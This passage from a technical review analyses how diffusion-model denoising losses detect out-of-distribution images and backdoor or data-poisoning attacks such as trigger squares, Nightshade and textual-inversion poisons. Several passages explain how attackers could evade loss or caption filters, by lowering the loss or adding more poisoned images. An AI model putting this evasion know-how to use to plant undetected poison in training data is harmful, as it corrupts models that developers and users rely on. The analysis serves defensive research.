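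The distance measure mattered as much as the reconstruction method. In the first row, switching from pixel distance to LPIPS raised the same model's one-step AUROC from 0.288 to 0.745. The last two rows seem to show the same problem as SVHN. With pixel distance, the model trained on images of Germany had higher errors on Louisiana than on Germany, but apparently so did the model trained on Louisiana. This would make sense if the Louisiana images are harder to denoise.

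ODEED was the best score for floods and among the worst for a change of region, probably because its models could restore pictures of unfamiliar places quite well at low noise. Its best noise level also depended on the task. With pixel distances, weak noise worked best for visible flooding and moderate noise for the before-and-after test, while with LPIPS the reverse was true. Le Bellier and Audebert chose the level on separate validation images, so a defender who has no examples of the anomaly could not tune the detector this way.

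A simpler test used a model trained on 8,000 cloud-free satellite images to detect images with more than 10% cloud cover. The one-step pixel score had an AUROC of 0.851, lower than the 0.883 for the image's average brightness. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the clear images, the diffusion score let through 29.1% of the cloudy ones, compared with 41.6% for brightness.

They also scored each region with the other region's model. For the before-and-after test in Louisiana, ODEED with LPIPS had an AUROC of 0.946 under the German model, practically the same as under the local one. But reconstruction errors rose on normal and foreign images alike, so a threshold set for one model would be wrong for the other. The AUROC does not register such a shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores. (In some of the flood tests the order suffered too. The AUROC of ODEED with pixel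 distances fell from 0.836 to 0.700 in Germany.)

### Combining many noise levels

In 2022, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues proposed DDPM-OOD, which adds noise to copies of an image at many levels, removes the noise from each copy in several steps, and combines the pixel and LPIPS distances between the reconstructions and the original. Strong noise removes most of the original, so the model has to fill in the picture from what it learned in training. A model that wasn't trained on house numbers is then more likely to reconstruct one as something else.

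Javid and colleagues reran this method and got an AUROC of 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the loss at weak noise had scored 0.148. But the method does not work in general. With a model trained on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, its AUROC against SVHN was only 0.208.

Goodier and Campbell's complexity-corrected score uses only the loss. It is the loss below a noise threshold k minus the loss over the whole noise range, and a low value indicates an out-of-distribution image. For example, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST can easily denoise an MNIST digit at weak noise but not at strong noise, so the difference is low. They scored 1,000 images from each dataset. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.784 for the loss over the whole range to 0.985 with k at half the range, and to 1.000 with k at a third or less. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.941 to between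 0.947 and 0.964, depending on k.

The AUROC of 0.941 for the uncorrected loss is puzzling, because the CIFAR-10 photographs have the higher average loss at all noise levels in their plot. Perhaps they treated low loss as the sign of an out-of-distribution image for this pair of datasets. If so, a detector that flags high losses would have had an AUROC of about 0.06, which would fit the 0.148 that Javid and colleagues measured.

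In both pairs, the foreign images are simpler than the training data, which is the case the correction was designed for. A foreign image with a lot of fine texture has a high loss at weak noise, which raises its score and makes it look more normal. The two pairs do not show how often this would matter.

### Comparing losses under several classes

All of these scores use one loss per image, without a class or a prompt. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) tested Top-K Diffusion Loss, a score that compares losses under different class conditions. This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to testing the prompt loss difference.

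The diffusion model learned to denoise image features rather than pixels or compressed images. These features are the 512 numbers produced for each picture by the layer before the final decision in ResNet-18, a network already trained to classify the dataset. The diffusion model sometimes received the class as a condition during training.

To score an image, they take the five classes that ResNet-18 considers most likely. For each class k they compute the loss L_k at the noisiest timestep, averaged over 20 repetitions. The score is the largest of the five values

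exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where the sum runs over the same five classes. Suppose the losses are 10, 14, 15, 15 and 16. The score is then 0.97, and the image counts as normal because one class fits it much better than the others. With losses of 10, 10.5, 10.5, 11 and 11 the score is 0.34, and the image looks foreign. Adding 100 to every loss changes neither result. The score therefore ignores whether the loss is high and measures only whether one class stands out.

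Järve and colleagues chose the noisiest timestep because their likelihood scores separated the groups more reliably near the noisy end and diffusion models learn to handle strong noise first. They tested on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that sorts foreign datasets into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones contain digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes.

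| Training data | Top-K loss, near / far | Exact likelihood, near / far | Classifier confidence, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.877 / 0.904 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.881 / 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.795 / 0.768 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.809 / 0.787 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.809 / 0.857 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.837 / 0.908 |

The exact likelihood comes from the same diffusion model without a class condition. On the two CIFAR datasets it did about as well as the Top-K loss, but on ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet classes) it was little better than chance on the near datasets. A simple Gaussian fitted to the same features did better there, scoring 0.709 and 0.772, so the diffusion model had probably not learned that distribution well. Comparing classes worked much better with the same weak model.

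Conditioning the model on a class and using a single likelihood did not improve detection. It changed the AUROC by at most about 0.001 on the CIFAR datasets and lowered it by two to four points on ImageNet-200. Any benefit from class conditioning must therefore come from comparing one class with another.

The last column gives the results for ResNet-18's confidence in its top class, after a standard rescaling called temperature scaling. This confidence score did better than the Top-K loss in all six cases, though narrowly in some, and it requires no diffusion model. The Top-K loss gets both its features and its five candidate classes from the same classifier, so it is hard to attribute much of its performance to the denoising loss.

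A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors. For CIFAR-10 and the near datasets, the Top-K loss had a false positive rate of 51% at a true positive rate of 95%, so a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies about half of the other.

The results show that the reversal on SVHN comes from working with pixels, not from diffusion models in general. In feature space, exact likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933. Järve and colleagues explain why the space matters. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio of the foreign density to the normal density. If foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, the foreign density is constant, and ranking inputs by their normal density alone is optimal. But inputs spread evenly over all possible pixel values would nearly all look like television static, and house numbers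 look nothing like static. Stretching or squeezing the space also changes which points have a high density.

Likelihoods were also more sensitive to training than the Top-K loss. On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of unseen normal images differed visibly from those of the training images, which Järve and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. A threshold set on the training images would then produce more false alarms than expected.

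### Detectors that measure something else

The more recent detectors that Javid and colleagues compare mostly measure how the model responds to an image, and rely less on the size of the error or not at all. DiffPath (2024) uses the speed and curvature of the deterministic path between an image and its noisy version. GEPC (2026) tests whether the model responds consistently to transformations of the image, such as flips. EigenScore (2026) uses the model to estimate how much the clean images that could have produced a noisy input differ from one another. Shirin Shoushtari, one of EigenScore's inventors, is also an author of *DUO*.

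A small example shows why such a measure can work where the error fails. Suppose all normal data points are at −1 or +1 and foreign points are at 0. Under strong noise, a noisy input could have come from either normal value, so the model predicts a value near 0. The squared error is then about 1 for normal points and almost 0 for foreign ones. Under weak noise, the prediction settles on −1 or +1, so foreign points have the larger error. However, a small change to the input changes the prediction most at 0, where the foreign points are. Javid and colleagues prove for a higher-dimensional version of this example that the uncertainty between the two values is on average greater for foreign inputs at every noise level.

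DUO combines this kind of sensitivity with the reconstruction error at weak noise. To measure sensitivity, it nudges a noisy image forwards and backwards in 32 random directions and records how the activations of one intermediate layer change. It then sums the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix, which measure the strength of the three dominant patterns of change. It rescales both parts using 500 normal images and takes a weighted average.

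The method chooses its layer and weights using rotated and flipped copies of normal images in place of out-of-distribution images. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. The resulting weight on the reconstruction error was only 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.51 for the CelebA model.

Javid and colleagues tested twelve pairs of datasets, with 500 normal and 500 foreign images per pair. The table lists AUROCs for eight of these pairs and the average over all twelve. "Loss" is the reconstruction error measured only at weak noise.

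| Training data against foreign data | Loss | DDPM-OOD | GEPC | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.866 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.558 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.148 | 0.944 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.122 | 0.870 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
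| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.697 | 0.496 | 0.563 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.462 | 0.427 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | 0.704 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

On average, DUO scored 0.059 higher than EigenScore, 0.113 higher than GEPC and 0.193 higher than the loss. The sensitivity part alone averaged 0.856, so it accounted for most of the gain over the loss. A diffusion model's negative log-likelihood averaged only 0.584, and 0.576 after correction for image complexity. DUO also needed much less computation than EigenScore, with 197 network evaluations and 0.28 seconds per image against 7,000 evaluations and 9.5 seconds.

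Results vary widely between dataset pairs, which the averages don't show. When the two datasets show different types of image, such as faces and house numbers, at least one detector usually scores close to perfect. The plain loss works very well on some of these pairs but does worse than chance on others, mostly depending on which dataset is simpler.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to tell apart because both contain small photographs of everyday things, with similar colours and textures but different categories. The loss separated them only slightly better than chance, and DDPM-OOD's best result was also only slightly better than chance. EigenScore and DUO reached 0.88 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but neither exceeded 0.66 when it was trained on CIFAR-100. The differences between these two methods on the two pairs are no larger than chance would produce with 500 images per group.

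Class labels seem to help most with the harder direction. The Top-K Diffusion Loss, which depends on a classifier trained with labels, had an AUROC of 0.777 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 0.868 for the reverse. The test procedures differed, so this comparison is rough.

For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DUO had an AUROC of 0.544 and the plain loss 0.697, so adding the sensitivity part made detection worse. In a separate experiment, Javid and colleagues used some CelebA images to choose the layer and noise levels, and the AUROC rose to 0.769. This approach requires examples of the anomaly to be detected. DiffPath scored higher still on this pair, 0.887, but it used a model trained on CelebA, the dataset that was supposed to be out-of-distribution.

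DUO's lead was wider on some larger images. With a model trained on human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, DUO detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for GEPC and 0.532 for EigenScore. With a model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64, it scored 0.952 on SVHN and 0.813 on close-up pictures of textures, but a later version of DiffPath did better on textures, at 0.860. All these figures, including those for the other methods, come from experiments run for the paper that introduced DUO.

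### Foreign datasets and small triggers

The images in SVHN and CelebA were not chosen to evade a detector, so an AUROC measured on them does not indicate how well the detector would work against an attacker who picks triggers for that purpose. An attacker with access to a similar diffusion model could try many triggers and keep one that leaves the loss in the normal range, or one that lowers it, as a plain patch might.

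A small trigger, like a scratch, can get lost when the loss is averaged over the whole image. A 3 × 3 pixel square covers less than 1% of a 32 × 32 image. Even if it tripled the loss on those pixels, the image's average loss would rise by less than 2%, and ordinary images can differ by far more than that. The closest test to a local change in these benchmarks is the one for visible flooding, where the raw loss had AUROCs between 0.597 and 0.757, but a flood usually covers much more of an image than a trigger does.

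The Top-K Diffusion Loss also cannot detect wrong labels, because it takes its candidate classes from a classifier and ignores the label that came with the image. A photograph of a dog captioned "garbage truck" would look normal as long as "dog" fits it well. Detecting the wrong caption would require comparing the loss under the given label with the loss under other labels.

The models in these tests, except possibly DiffPath's, were trained only on normal images, but a defender often has only the suspect dataset to train on.

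## An experiment with a class-conditional model trained on poisoned images

Pan and colleagues computed denoising losses with a model trained on poisoned images. They used it as a diffusion classifier, which scores each test image under every class. If the model has learned to associate a trigger with one class, the trigger can lower the loss under that class and raise it under the others.

### How a diffusion classifier decides

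A classifier needs the probability of each class given an image, while a diffusion model provides an estimate of the probability of an image given its class. Li and colleagues get from one to the other with Bayes' rule. They assume that all classes are equally likely beforehand and use the negative of the denoising loss in place of log p(x|c), which gives

p(c_i|x) ≈ exp(−L(x, c_i)) / Σ_j exp(−L(x, c_j))

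Here L is the denoising loss, summed over the image's pixels, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. Li and colleagues weight all timesteps equally, instead of by the weights of the likelihood bound, because accuracy fell when they used weights different from those used in training. Their method classified 79.1% of ImageNet test images correctly with DiT, a class-conditional model of ImageNet photographs, without further training.

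The Top-K Diffusion Loss of Järve, Haavel and Kull has the same form, restricted to five classes. Its decision also depends only on differences in loss between classes, so a trigger affects the decision only if it changes the loss more for some classes than for others.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a similar classifier meant to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. A classifier that withstands these images may still fail against poisoning, because a poisoned dataset changes the model that computes the losses.

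### Results on CIFAR-10

Pan and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with their black and white square as the trigger and deer as the target class. The square's stated size is a tenth of the image, which would be about 3 × 3 of the 32 × 32 pixels if it refers to side length. They compared a diffusion model that used EDM, a design Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2022, with a standard ResNet-18 classifier.

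The poisoning ratio for CIFAR-10 appears to be a share of all 50,000 training images, not only of those outside the target class. In a plot of the training data, 9.1% of the images labelled "deer" have the trigger at a ratio of 1%, and 50% have it at a ratio of 10%. Those shares correspond to 500 and 5,000 poisoned images alongside 5,000 genuine deer.

In the table below, accuracy is measured on clean test images. The last four columns differ in how many of the highest denoising losses Pan and colleagues discarded before picking the class.

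| Poisoning ratio | Measure | ResNet-18 | Nothing discarded | Top 1% discarded | Top 5% discarded | Top 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accuracy | 94.85% | 95.56% | 95.07% | 93.67% | 92.32% |
| 1% | ASR | 99.40% | 62.38% | 23.57% | 15.00% | 13.62% |
| 5% | Accuracy | 94.61% | 94.83% | 94.58% | 92.86% | 91.78% |
| 5% | ASR | 100.00% | 97.04% | 68.86% | 45.43% | 39.00% |
| 10% | Accuracy | 94.08% | 94.71% | 93.60% | 92.54% | 90.87% |
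| 10% | ASR | 100.00% | 98.57% | 75.77% | 52.82% | 45.66% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier is more robust than the standard one, but without a filter, its advantage is large enough to be useful only at the lowest poisoning ratio. At ratios of 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images with either classifier, so the diffusion model had learned the backdoor too.

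The filter made a much larger difference. Discarding the highest 10% of losses cut the ASR from 62.38% to 13.62% at a poisoning ratio of 1%, and from 98.57% to 45.66% at a ratio of 10%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.2 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. Discarding only the top 1% lowered the ASR by 39, 28 and 23 points at the three poisoning ratios, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

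Stronger filtering helped less when fewer images were poisoned. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, raising the filtering rate from 5% to 10% lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.4 points and accuracy by about as much. At a ratio of 10%, the same change lowered the ASR by 7.2 points and accuracy by 1.7. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning ratio can't tell whether stronger filtering will lower the ASR by much more than it lowers accuracy. Even with the strongest filter, the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the triggered images at a ratio of 10%.

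Pan and colleagues report the figures without error bars and do not state the noise levels or the number of noise samples used to compute them. Differences of about a point may not be meaningful.

### Which losses the filter discards

Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to high losses in the trigger area when the poisoned model scores a triggered image under a non-target class. They do not say whether each loss value is for a whole test image, one noise sample, or one pixel.

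The filter cannot be discarding whole images. If it removed 10% of the triggered test images, and the attack had succeeded on every one of them, the ASR at a poisoning ratio of 1% would fall from 62.38% to about 58%, far above the reported 13.62%. Discarding whole noise samples would not fit the explanation either, because the trigger is in the image whatever noise is added. The losses are almost certainly for individual pixels, or for the separate colour values of pixels.

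The trigger's size is consistent with this interpretation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the top 1% is about 31 of them, and a 3 × 3 trigger covers 27. If the trigger has the highest losses, even the weakest filter is large enough to remove nearly all of it. The filter also works without information about the trigger's location.

The filter should work better if it averages each pixel's loss over many noise samples before ranking the pixels. In the Gaussian example at ᾱ = 0.5, with a trigger of 27 values that lie three standard deviations from the model's mean, a 1% filter removes more than 20 of the 27 if it ranks averaged losses. It removes only about 6 if it ranks the errors from a single noise sample, because most of the pixels it removes are ordinary ones whose noise happened to produce large errors.

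### A worked example with 100 pixels

A smaller version of the Gaussian example shows how the trigger outweighs the rest of the image and how the filter can reverse this. A 100-pixel image of a cat carries the trigger in four of its pixels. At ᾱ = 0.5, a pixel's expected loss is 0.25 plus a quarter of its squared distance from the model's mean for the given class.

Under "cat", the 96 content pixels have an average squared distance of 1 and an average loss of 0.5. Under "deer", the expected means are off by 0.5, which raises the average squared distance to 1.25 and the average loss to 0.5625. The trigger pixels, however, have a lower loss under "deer". The training images labelled "cat" never contain the trigger, so under that label its pixels lie three standard deviations from the expected mean and have a loss of 2.5 each. Under "deer", the model has learned these exact values, so each pixel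 has the lowest possible loss of 0.25.

| | Loss under "cat" | Loss under "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| 96 content pixels | 48 | 54 |
| 4 trigger pixels | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 55 |
| Total without the four largest losses | 48 | 52.75 |

The total loss over the 96 content pixels is 6 lower under "cat", but the total over the four trigger pixels is 9 lower under "deer", so the classifier picks "deer" and the attack succeeds. The trigger outweighs the content because each content pixel distinguishes only weakly between the classes. The filter then drops the four largest losses under each class. This removes the trigger pixels under "cat", which lowers the total by 10, but removes content pixels under "deer", which lowers the total by only 2.25, so the classifier now picks "cat".

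That calculation overstates how well the filter works because it gives every content pixel the average loss. Real pixels vary, and the four largest content losses under "deer" are well above the average, at about 2 each if the pixel values follow a normal distribution. Dropping them then brings the "deer" total down to about 47, slightly below the total for "cat". The attack still wins on average, but its lead shrinks from 3 to less than 1, and its success rate falls from about 89% of images to somewhat under two thirds.

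Dropping ten pixels instead of four gives totals of about 39.0 for "cat" and 39.5 for "deer", so the correct class now leads. The filter has to remove more than the trigger before this happens, which may partly explain why the ASR on CIFAR-10 kept falling beyond the 1% filter. If a defender knew where the trigger was and dropped the same four pixels under both classes, the totals would be 48 and 54, and the comparison would use all the evidence in the content.

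The example also suggests why the filter had less effect at high poisoning ratios. The poisoned images labelled "deer" are photographs of nine other classes. When there are 5,000 of them, the model trains on more than 500 triggered cats labelled "deer", compared with about 56 at a ratio of 1%. It can therefore learn that an image labelled "deer" with the trigger may well show a cat, so the content pixels fit "deer" better than they otherwise would. If their means under "deer" are off by 0.25 instead of 0.5, the simple calculation gives filtered totals of 48 and 48.4, and the correct class barely leads.

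Filtering the losses cannot stop the trigger from influencing the predicted noise in the rest of the image. The filter removes the trigger pixels from the sum only after the network has made its prediction from an image that still contains them. Covering or replacing the suspicious pixels and then recomputing the losses would address this, but the edited image might be unusual in a new way.

### The same trigger under two prompts

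In the example, an ordinary pixel has an average loss of 0.5, while a trigger pixel averages 2.5 under the prompt "cat" and 0.25 under "deer". The same pattern, scored by the same model at the same noise level, therefore looks anomalous under "cat" and more normal than an ordinary pixel under "deer".

This matters most for a defender who wants to clean a training set. Each poisoned image comes with the attacker's caption, which is the obvious condition to use. Under that caption, the triggered cat has a total loss of 55, compared with about 50 for a genuine deer without the trigger. The excess comes entirely from the cat, which doesn't fit the caption. The trigger lowers the loss, since the same cat without it has a loss of 56.25. If the model has learned that some triggered images show cats, the excess shrinks further, and in the extreme case the poisoned image has a loss of 49, below the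 genuine deer. A filter that discards high-loss images would then keep the poisoned image and be more likely to discard real deer.

Scoring an image under its true class would show the trigger as a region of high loss, but a defender who knew the true class of every image could find the wrong captions without the loss. For a test image without a caption, a defender can compute the loss under each class and look for a small region where it is low under one class and high under the others, of which CIFAR-10 has nine.

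Genuine features of a class behave in the same way. Antlers should also be easier to denoise under "deer" than under "truck", and the typicality score of Siglidis and colleagues picked out real objects as well as artefacts. Distinguishing a trigger from a genuine feature requires further evidence, such as the same small pattern appearing on images with otherwise unrelated content.

### From robust classification to detection

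Pan and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the classifier assigned triggered images to the attacker's target class. They did not use the loss to separate triggered images from clean ones, and their table contains no AUROC, recall or false positive rate for that task. A lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier recognised more triggered images correctly, since an image that is no longer classified as "deer" can still be assigned to another wrong class.

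One could turn the filter into a detector by flagging every image whose predicted class changes when the filter is on. The published figures give a lower bound on this test's recall. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the 1% filter lowered the ASR by 38.8 points, so at least 38.8% of the triggered images changed class. At a ratio of 10%, the lower bound is 22.8%. The false positive rate is harder to estimate because the drops in clean accuracy, 0.5 and 1.1 points, don't show how many clean images, if any, moved from a wrong class to the right one or to another wrong class.

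The table also covers only one dataset and one trigger, and that trigger suits a pixel filter well because it is small and has high contrast. The faint Hello Kitty overlay should affect the loss a little at every pixel, leaving no small group of very high losses to discard. The same should be true of WaNet, an attack used in other experiments, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. A filter that removes 10% of the pixels would leave most of either trigger's effect in the sum.

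### When the caption is correct

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger and adversarial noise only to images that already belong to the target class, and leaves their captions unchanged. The noise makes the real content harder for an image classifier to use, which pushes the classifier to rely on the trigger.

When Pan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on such data, it learned the trigger but not the false association. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, 82% of the images it generated from the target prompt contained the trigger, and all of them showed the right kind of object. They report that the adversarial noise had little effect on the diffusion model, so they do not count the result as poisoning in the classical sense. An image classifier trained on the same data may still acquire a backdoor.

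Comparing losses under different captions would not find these images. In the 100-pixel example, a deer with the trigger has a loss of 49 under "deer" and 64 under "cat", while a deer without it has losses of 50 and 56.25. The trigger makes the image fit its own caption slightly better and the other caption much worse, so the poisoned image looks like an especially good example of its class. An unusually large prompt loss difference in favour of the given caption might be a warning sign, but it would also flag clean images with distinctive class features, such as a deer with prominent antlers.

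Pan and colleagues also tested wrong captions without a trigger. They relabelled 10% of the non-target images as garbage trucks without altering the pictures, and about half of the images that the model then generated for "a photo of a garbage truck" showed something else. A pixel filter would not detect these poisoned samples because they contain no trigger. Only the mismatch between the content and the caption could raise the loss.

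### Trigger amplification is a separate result

The same paper reports AUROCs for detecting poisoned images, but these are not evidence about the denoising loss. They rest on a finding that Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification, which means that a poisoned model generates images with the trigger more often than the trigger occurs in the training images for the same prompt. When the black and white square was added to 10% of the non-target images in ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, about half of the training images captioned as garbage trucks had the trigger. The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from that caption.

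Some of those pictures, 19.4% of the total, showed garbage trucks with the trigger, although no photograph of a garbage truck in the training data had it. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, most of the triggered pictures were of this kind. The model had evidently linked the trigger to the caption itself, not only to the mislabelled photographs. This supports the worked example's assumption that the trigger has a low loss under the target prompt, but only indirectly, because the evidence comes from generated pictures and a different model.

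Pan and colleagues then ran two existing detectors on the generated images and the original training images. Cognitive Distillation searches for a small mask that captures what a classifier relies on in an image, and a very small mask is treated as a sign of a trigger. STRIP uses the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Both depend on an image classifier trained on the poisoned data, and neither uses a denoising loss.

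The AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 36 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.251. The comparisons covered three datasets, two triggers and three poisoning ratios. For the Hello Kitty trigger on ImageNette at a ratio of 5%, STRIP's AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.990. A defender can use high scores on generated images to detect that a dataset is poisoned, but still has to find the poisoned samples among the originals, because the flagged images are new.

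Another defence avoids that search by training a new classifier only on the generated images. For the square trigger on ImageNette at a poisoning ratio of 1%, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 87.1% to 0.65%, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. At a ratio of 5%, the ASR was still 55.6%, because the diffusion model generated many images showing the wrong object along with the trigger.

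## Tests of loss filtering on poisoned training data

Pan and colleagues computed losses with a model that had already learned the trigger. A developer who collects captioned images from the web can instead filter them before training, using an earlier model that has not learned from the poison. The developer computes each image's loss given its caption and removes the pairs with the highest losses. A mislabelled pair, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, should have one of the highest losses.

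### The loss filter and Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, tested this filter on their own attack, which has no trigger. The attack makes a text-to-image model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". Their first, cruder version paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Nightshade itself starts from real photographs of dogs with accurate captions and changes the pixels slightly. People still see a dog, but the features the model extracts resemble those of a cat. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a way for artists and other rights holders to deter companies from training on their work without permission, so the "attacker" may be the owner of the images.

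The attack needs few images because even a very large dataset contains few examples of most concepts. One target model was trained from scratch on a million captioned images, of which only 2,260 on average were related to each targeted concept. About 50 Nightshade images were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% to 80%, where success means that an image generated for the concept does not show it. The crude version needed 500 images to reach 77% on the same model.

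To test loss filtering, Shan and colleagues made 300 Nightshade images per concept and computed training losses with a clean pretrained model. At a false positive rate of 10%, the filter removed 141 of the 300 poisoned images (47% recall) with a precision of 73%. The remaining 159 were more than enough for the attack, so its success rate fell by less than 5%.

The variety of clean data may explain why loss filtering also flags clean examples. Web collections contain cluttered scenes, odd pictures and captions that barely describe the image, and many of these have high losses although nobody has tampered with them. Discarding them also removes unusual clean images that help a model with rare cases.

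If the losses of clean and poisoned images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a recall of 47% at an FPR of 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. A filter with this recall is of little use against an attack that still works after losing half its images, though the AUROC would be decent on an image benchmark. An attacker who expects the filter can supply about 1.9 times as many poisoned images so that the original number remains after filtering.

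The difference between the loss with the given caption and the loss with no caption might do better against clutter, though not against bad captions. Shan and colleagues did not test this measure, and they do not state which noise levels they used.

### Checking whether the caption fits

Many dataset builders already remove bad image-caption pairs with an alignment model, a separate network that scores how well a caption describes an image. Shan and colleagues tried this on both versions of their attack. On the crudely mislabelled images, the alignment model had a recall of 89% and a precision of 91% at a false positive rate of 10%. If an attacker supplied 1,000 such images, about 110 would pass the filter, far fewer than the 500 needed for an attack success rate of 77%.

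On Nightshade images, recall was only 47% and precision 63%, and removing the flagged images lowered the attack success rate by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because alignment models rely on high-level features, while the feature extractors in text-to-image models must preserve the fine detail needed to reconstruct an image. A perturbation designed for the feature extractor would therefore have little effect on the alignment model, which would still match an image of a dog to its caption. They add that a specially adapted alignment model might do better.

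Replacing every caption with a machine-written one failed for much the same reason, lowering the attack success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model usually recognised the real subject and wrote the targeted word, or a related one, back into the caption.

### What the precision figures depend on

The loss filter and the alignment filter had the same recall on Nightshade at the same stated FPR, yet their precision was 73% and 63%. The reason may lie in π, the share of poisoned images in the test set:

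precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR)

Solving for the share gives

π / (1 − π) = precision · FPR / ((1 − precision) · recall)

For the loss filter, the right-hand side is 0.73 · 0.10 / (0.27 · 0.47), or about 0.58, so about 37% of the test images must have been poisoned. The other two results imply different shares.

| Filter | Poison | Recall | Precision | Implied share of poison |
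|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| Alignment | Mislabelled images | 89% | 91% | 53% |
| Alignment | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | 27% |

Shan and colleagues give the number of poisoned images per concept but not the number of clean images they mixed with them. With 300 poisoned images and a 10% FPR, the three shares would mean about 520, 260 and 830 clean ones. Alternatively, the mix may always have been the same and the actual FPRs may have differed from 10%. They measured the alignment filter's FPR on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and the clean images used for the precision figures may have come from elsewhere. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the three rows would require FPRs of about 17%, 9% and 28%. Either way, the ten-point gap in precision is no evidence that the loss filter is better than the alignment filter.

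In a real collection, poison is much rarer than in any of these tests. If 1,000 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a loss filter with the same recall and FPR flags 470 poisoned images and 9,900 clean ones, a precision of about 4.5%. The training runs in *Nightshade* had even smaller shares of poison. For updates of existing models, the main text gives 100,000 clean images. With 300 poisoned images added, the precision would be 1.4%. (An appendix gives 50,000 clean images, which would make it 2.7%.) For the model trained on a million images, the precision would be 0.14%, or about 700 clean images discarded for each poisoned one.

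The filter is more precise if the developer knows which concept to check. Among the 2,260 clean images related to an average concept, it would wrongly flag about 226, so with 141 correct detections its precision would be 38%. But the poisoned concept is hard to find. Shan and colleagues considered looking for words that suddenly become more common, and compared pairs of random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between two clean samples. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the attacked concepts.

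The share of poisoned data is stated for only one detector, which looks for images whose training gradients would push the model's weights in an unusual direction. When 1% of the dataset was poisoned, it detected fewer than 32% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 10%, so at most about 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

### Perturbations that raise or lower the loss

Shan and colleagues base their filter on the idea that poisoned data has a high loss during training. Their method for making the images only brings features closer together while limiting the visible change, so the high loss is a by-product. Other perturbations target the loss directly. Anyone with a similar diffusion model can calculate which small pixel changes would raise an image's loss, and the opposite changes lower it. Both kinds can make an image harmful to train on, so an attacker can choose whether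 to raise or lower the loss.

If a perturbation lowers the loss on poisoned images, a filter that removes high-loss images can slightly increase the proportion of poisoned images in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images carry such a perturbation, and the filter flags 10% of the clean images but only 2% of the poisoned ones. It removes 9,900 clean images and 20 poisoned ones, which raises the poisoned share from 1% to 1.09%.

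Flagging both very high and very low losses would cover both kinds, but it would catch fewer high-loss poisoned images at the same false-positive rate. If the filter in *Nightshade* had flagged 5% of clean images at each end instead of 10% at the top, its recall would have dropped from 47% to about 33%, again assuming normal distributions with the same spread.

### Poisons against textual inversion

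*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested perturbations of both signs. Textual inversion teaches a model a new object from a few pictures. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers that represent one new word in the prompt, to lower the denoising loss on the pictures. Someone who doesn't want a model to learn from their pictures can poison them before putting them online.

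The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six existing or adapted poisons, each of which could change a pixel value by at most a sixteenth of its range. ADM+ and SDS+ raise the denoising loss, while ADM− and SDS− lower it. EA moves the image's latent towards that of an unrelated picture, without regard to the loss. DA targets the process the model uses to generate images.

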